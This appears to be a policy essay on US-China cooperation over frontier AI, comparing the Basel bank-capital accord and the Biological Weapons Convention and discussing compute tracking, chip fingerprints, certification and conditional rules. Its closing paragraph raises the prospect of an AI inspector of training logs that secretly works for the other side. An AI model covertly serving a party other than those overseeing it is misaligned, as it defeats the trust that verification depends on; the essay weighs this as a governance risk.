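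Bessent gave a narrower list on November 10. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. In a column for the Chinese outlet Caixin two weeks later, Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but noted that alerts come only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Exchanging test methods would help but wouldn't oblige anyone to run the tests.

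Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That is broader than the Lima statement, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. "Involvement" could arguably include a commander approving a thousand targets an hour from a computer's list.

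In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and says the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". He may be right, since rivals often agree to avoid accidents while competing over everything else. But Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A joint rule that slowed both countries equally would preserve that lead. His reluctance makes sense if he expects China to cheat, or if he wants to widen the lead.

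On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter bound nobody, including the signatories' employers. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, which Trump rejected. The official dialogue with China has covered alerts and testing but not the pace of development. The letter's emphasis on tools is still sensible, because a president who wanted to offer Beijing a joint slowdown today would have no agreed way to show that American companies had slowed down or to check that Chinese ones had.

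### How bank regulators brought in Japan

Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. A bank with more capital is safer, but it can lend less for each dollar its owners put in. After Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in 1982, Congress told American regulators to demand more capital. American banks responded with a version of the race argument, objecting that they would lose business to Japanese banks, which often operated with much less capital. The rule did put American banks at a disadvantage, because it directly raised the cost of every loan.

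The regulators responded by widening the rule. Ethan Kapstein tells the story in *Governing the Global Economy* (1994):

1. In January 1987, the United States and Britain announced a common standard for their own banks.
2. Together they controlled entry to New York and London, the two most important financial centres. Foreign banks needed their permission to open or expand there, and the regulators could make that permission depend on capital.
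3. Japan couldn't afford to have its banks shut out, and other European countries didn't want two governments to write the world's standard alone. Both had reason to negotiate.
4. In July 1988, supervisors from 12 countries, meeting in the Swiss city of Basel, agreed on a minimum of 8% by the end of 1992.

The 8% requirement applied to a bank's assets after they were weighted by risk. An ordinary loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted for half, and a bond issued by a rich country's government counted for nothing. A bank with $100 million in company loans therefore needed $8 million of capital, and one with $100 million in mortgages needed $4 million. Because the accord was not a treaty, each country wrote it into its own rules, and its own supervisors checked the banks' books. More than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of it.

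Japanese banks' shares in other companies had risen greatly in value, and in return the accord let the banks count 45% of those paper gains towards part of the requirement. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the accord was more an American attempt to move costs onto Japanese banks than a joint solution to a common danger. If so, the accord shows that a country can use its market to impose a rule on a reluctant rival, but it's weaker evidence that rivals will cooperate once they understand a shared risk.

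Banks soon learned to meet the standard without becoming safer. The standard required as much capital for a loan to a solid company as for a loan to a shaky one, so a bank could sell the safe loans and keep the risky ones. It could also move loans into a separate company and promise to lend that company money if it ran short. If the promise lasted less than a year, it required no capital. In 2000, the Federal Reserve economist David Jones described how such techniques let banks cut their required capital with little or no reduction in risk. When the financial crisis began in 2007, many banks had to take back losses on loans they had moved off their books.

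The accord did answer the complaint about Japan, but its history is a reason to be careful about what a joint rule measures. AI laws in California and Europe use training computation as a proxy for danger, much as bankers used the 8% ratio. Developers could respond by training just below the limit, or by training a smaller model to copy a larger one's answers.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It took effect in 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its depositaries. Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme on his own in 1969.

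The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By the time the convention took effect, the Soviet Union was already expanding its weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials were suspicious but had no proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

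This is one of the strongest examples for supporters of the race argument. The United States gave up biological weapons, first alone and then by treaty, and the Soviet Union built more of them. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), some Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. A treaty therefore does little to reassure either side, including one that is breaking it, if nobody can check compliance.

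But giving up germ weapons did not obviously leave the United States worse off. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, and the nuclear deterrent still worked when the Soviet Union cheated on the treaty. Giving up AI would be a much greater sacrifice if AI became the basis of military and economic power. The treaty's record is therefore more worrying for an agreement to stop building superintelligence than for one that requires safety tests.

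Governments later tried to add inspections. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft protocol. It argued that inspectors wouldn't catch a determined cheater, because the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and that visits would expose American companies' secrets. Opponents of inspecting AI laboratories can make the same two arguments today.

### Four conditions for a joint rule

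The two precedents suggest that a coordinated rule needs something countable, a way to verify the count, a penalty for staying out, and gains for both sides. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

| Condition | Basel accord | Biological Weapons Convention | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something countable | Capital as a share of weighted assets | Very little | Chips and training computation, but not danger itself |
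| A way to check | National supervisors read the books | None | Satellites can find large sites, but no inspections exist |
| Penalty for staying out | Risk of losing New York and London | A complaint that a veto could block | None tied to a safety rule |
| Gains for both | Safer banks, and continued market access for Japan | No race in weapons of doubtful use | Fewer accidents and less risk of losing control |

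Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". This is true of a model's capabilities, but the chips and data centres used to train it are easier to count, so a joint rule would probably have to start with them.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how such monitoring could work. Governments would track advanced chips from the few factories that make them. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a log of the whole training run, and inspectors would check the log against the fingerprints on a sample of chips. They could then tell whether the developer had trained a model above the agreed limit, and they would not need to take a copy of the model.

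Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. An Nvidia H100 might manage 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that rate, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, with an estimated capacity of 81,000 such chips, would need about five weeks for a training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. A cheat would have to hide something closer to Horinger, with its cooling towers and hundreds of megawatts of power. Satellite images can help inspectors find such a site, but they give only a rough idea of how many chips are inside and can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

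### Certification, shared research and conditional rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes restricting trade with countries that do not enforce shared AI standards. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify the countries that enforce them, rather than certifying individual companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and would refuse to sell them chips and other inputs for building AI. The proposal is modelled on international aviation, where a country with inadequate safety oversight can have its airlines barred from foreign airports. The scheme would not cover military AI.

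Market access worked as leverage in 1987 because Japanese banks needed New York and London. Japan, unlike China, was also an American ally that depended on the United States for its defence. China's AI companies have a huge home market that is already closed to ChatGPT. Washington has also used up much of its leverage, since it withholds the best chips regardless of what China does about safety. It could offer to relax the controls in return for a joint rule, but that would speed up Chinese development, and Bessent reported in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200s they are already allowed to buy. Certification would probably work better on countries with smaller markets, and that would at least stop developers from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. Even there, customs officers would find it hard to tell whether an uncertified model had helped to design a car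 or write its software.

Shared safety research requires less of both sides. A Tsinghua scholar, as summarised by aisafetychina, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrower work, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and joint exercises for AI emergencies. She warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Joint exercises could reduce that danger without either country slowing down. But some safety research is also useful for attacks. A good test of whether a model can break into a power grid contains much of what is needed to train one to do so. The two governments could share the results and the general method while keeping the test itself secret, but each would then have to take the other's results partly on trust.

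If one country restricts its AI developers first, its rival may prefer not to follow. Conditional rules address this problem. A legislature could pass a light duty that applies immediately and a stricter one that takes effect only when the rival adopts an equivalent, and lapses if the rival abandons it. For example, American law might require developers to wait two weeks before using a new model for AI research, or two months if China also required two months. If China refused, American companies would lose little.

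John F. Kennedy used this approach in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Less than two months later, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. The offer was not the only cause, since they had been negotiating for years. Fallout from an atmospheric test is also easy to detect from abroad, while it is hard to tell whether an AI laboratory has observed a two-month wait. The best first candidates for conditional rules are therefore duties that outsiders can see, such as publishing safety test results before a model's release. China could add such a duty quickly, because its public chatbots already need approval.

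Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) that federal cooperation may be slow and that California could start building trust and institutions before others do. The state could exchange information with China or copy a Chinese rule, but the US Constitution doesn't let states make treaties, so California couldn't commit the federal government to anything.

### Cheating, better algorithms and secrecy

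An agreement can be useful without catching every violation, as long as neither side could get too far by cheating before the other noticed and responded. Sceptics expect China to cheat, and the Soviet germ programme shows that a government can hide a huge effort for many years. If the United States leads by seven months and both countries pause, China would need to work in secret for more than seven months at its usual pace to come out ahead. A four-month lead would give American intelligence only about four months to detect the work. If AI sped up the secret research, even seven months of warning might shrink to three or four. China, as the country behind, has more to fear from American cheating, because secret American progress would widen the existing gap. Beijing therefore has its own reason to want inspections, although it might prefer no agreement to one that froze it in second place.

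The objection that algorithms keep improving is harder to answer. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling each year to about a third of what it had been the year before. At that rate, the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips that needed almost eight years could get the same result in under 11 months if it started two years later. Such a cluster uses a megawatt or two and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Moonshot has already come close to the performance of an American model while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

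Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, which would work for a while. But each cut would bring in more universities and small companies, and inspectors would eventually have to watch machines that anybody can buy. Limits on computation are therefore better at delaying access to a capability than at preventing it permanently. The delay could still give defenders a year or two to repair their software, or give researchers that long to learn how to control the next generation of models. Its value relative to the trouble of inspections depends on whether governments use the time.

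An inspector who can see enough to verify a rule may also see enough to steal the model. American companies worry about Chinese espionage, and Chinese companies would worry just as much that an American inspector could identify their suppliers and help the US government tighten its export controls. Shavit's fingerprints reduce the problem because they let a developer show that a training run stayed below the limit without handing over the model. But a government that owns the chips could try to tamper with the software that makes the fingerprints, and nobody has tested the system between hostile countries.

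Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements. For instance, both countries could let an AI inspector read the training logs, report only whether the developer followed the rule, and then erase what it had read. They would first have to agree on who trains the inspector and be confident that it isn't secretly working for the other side, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.
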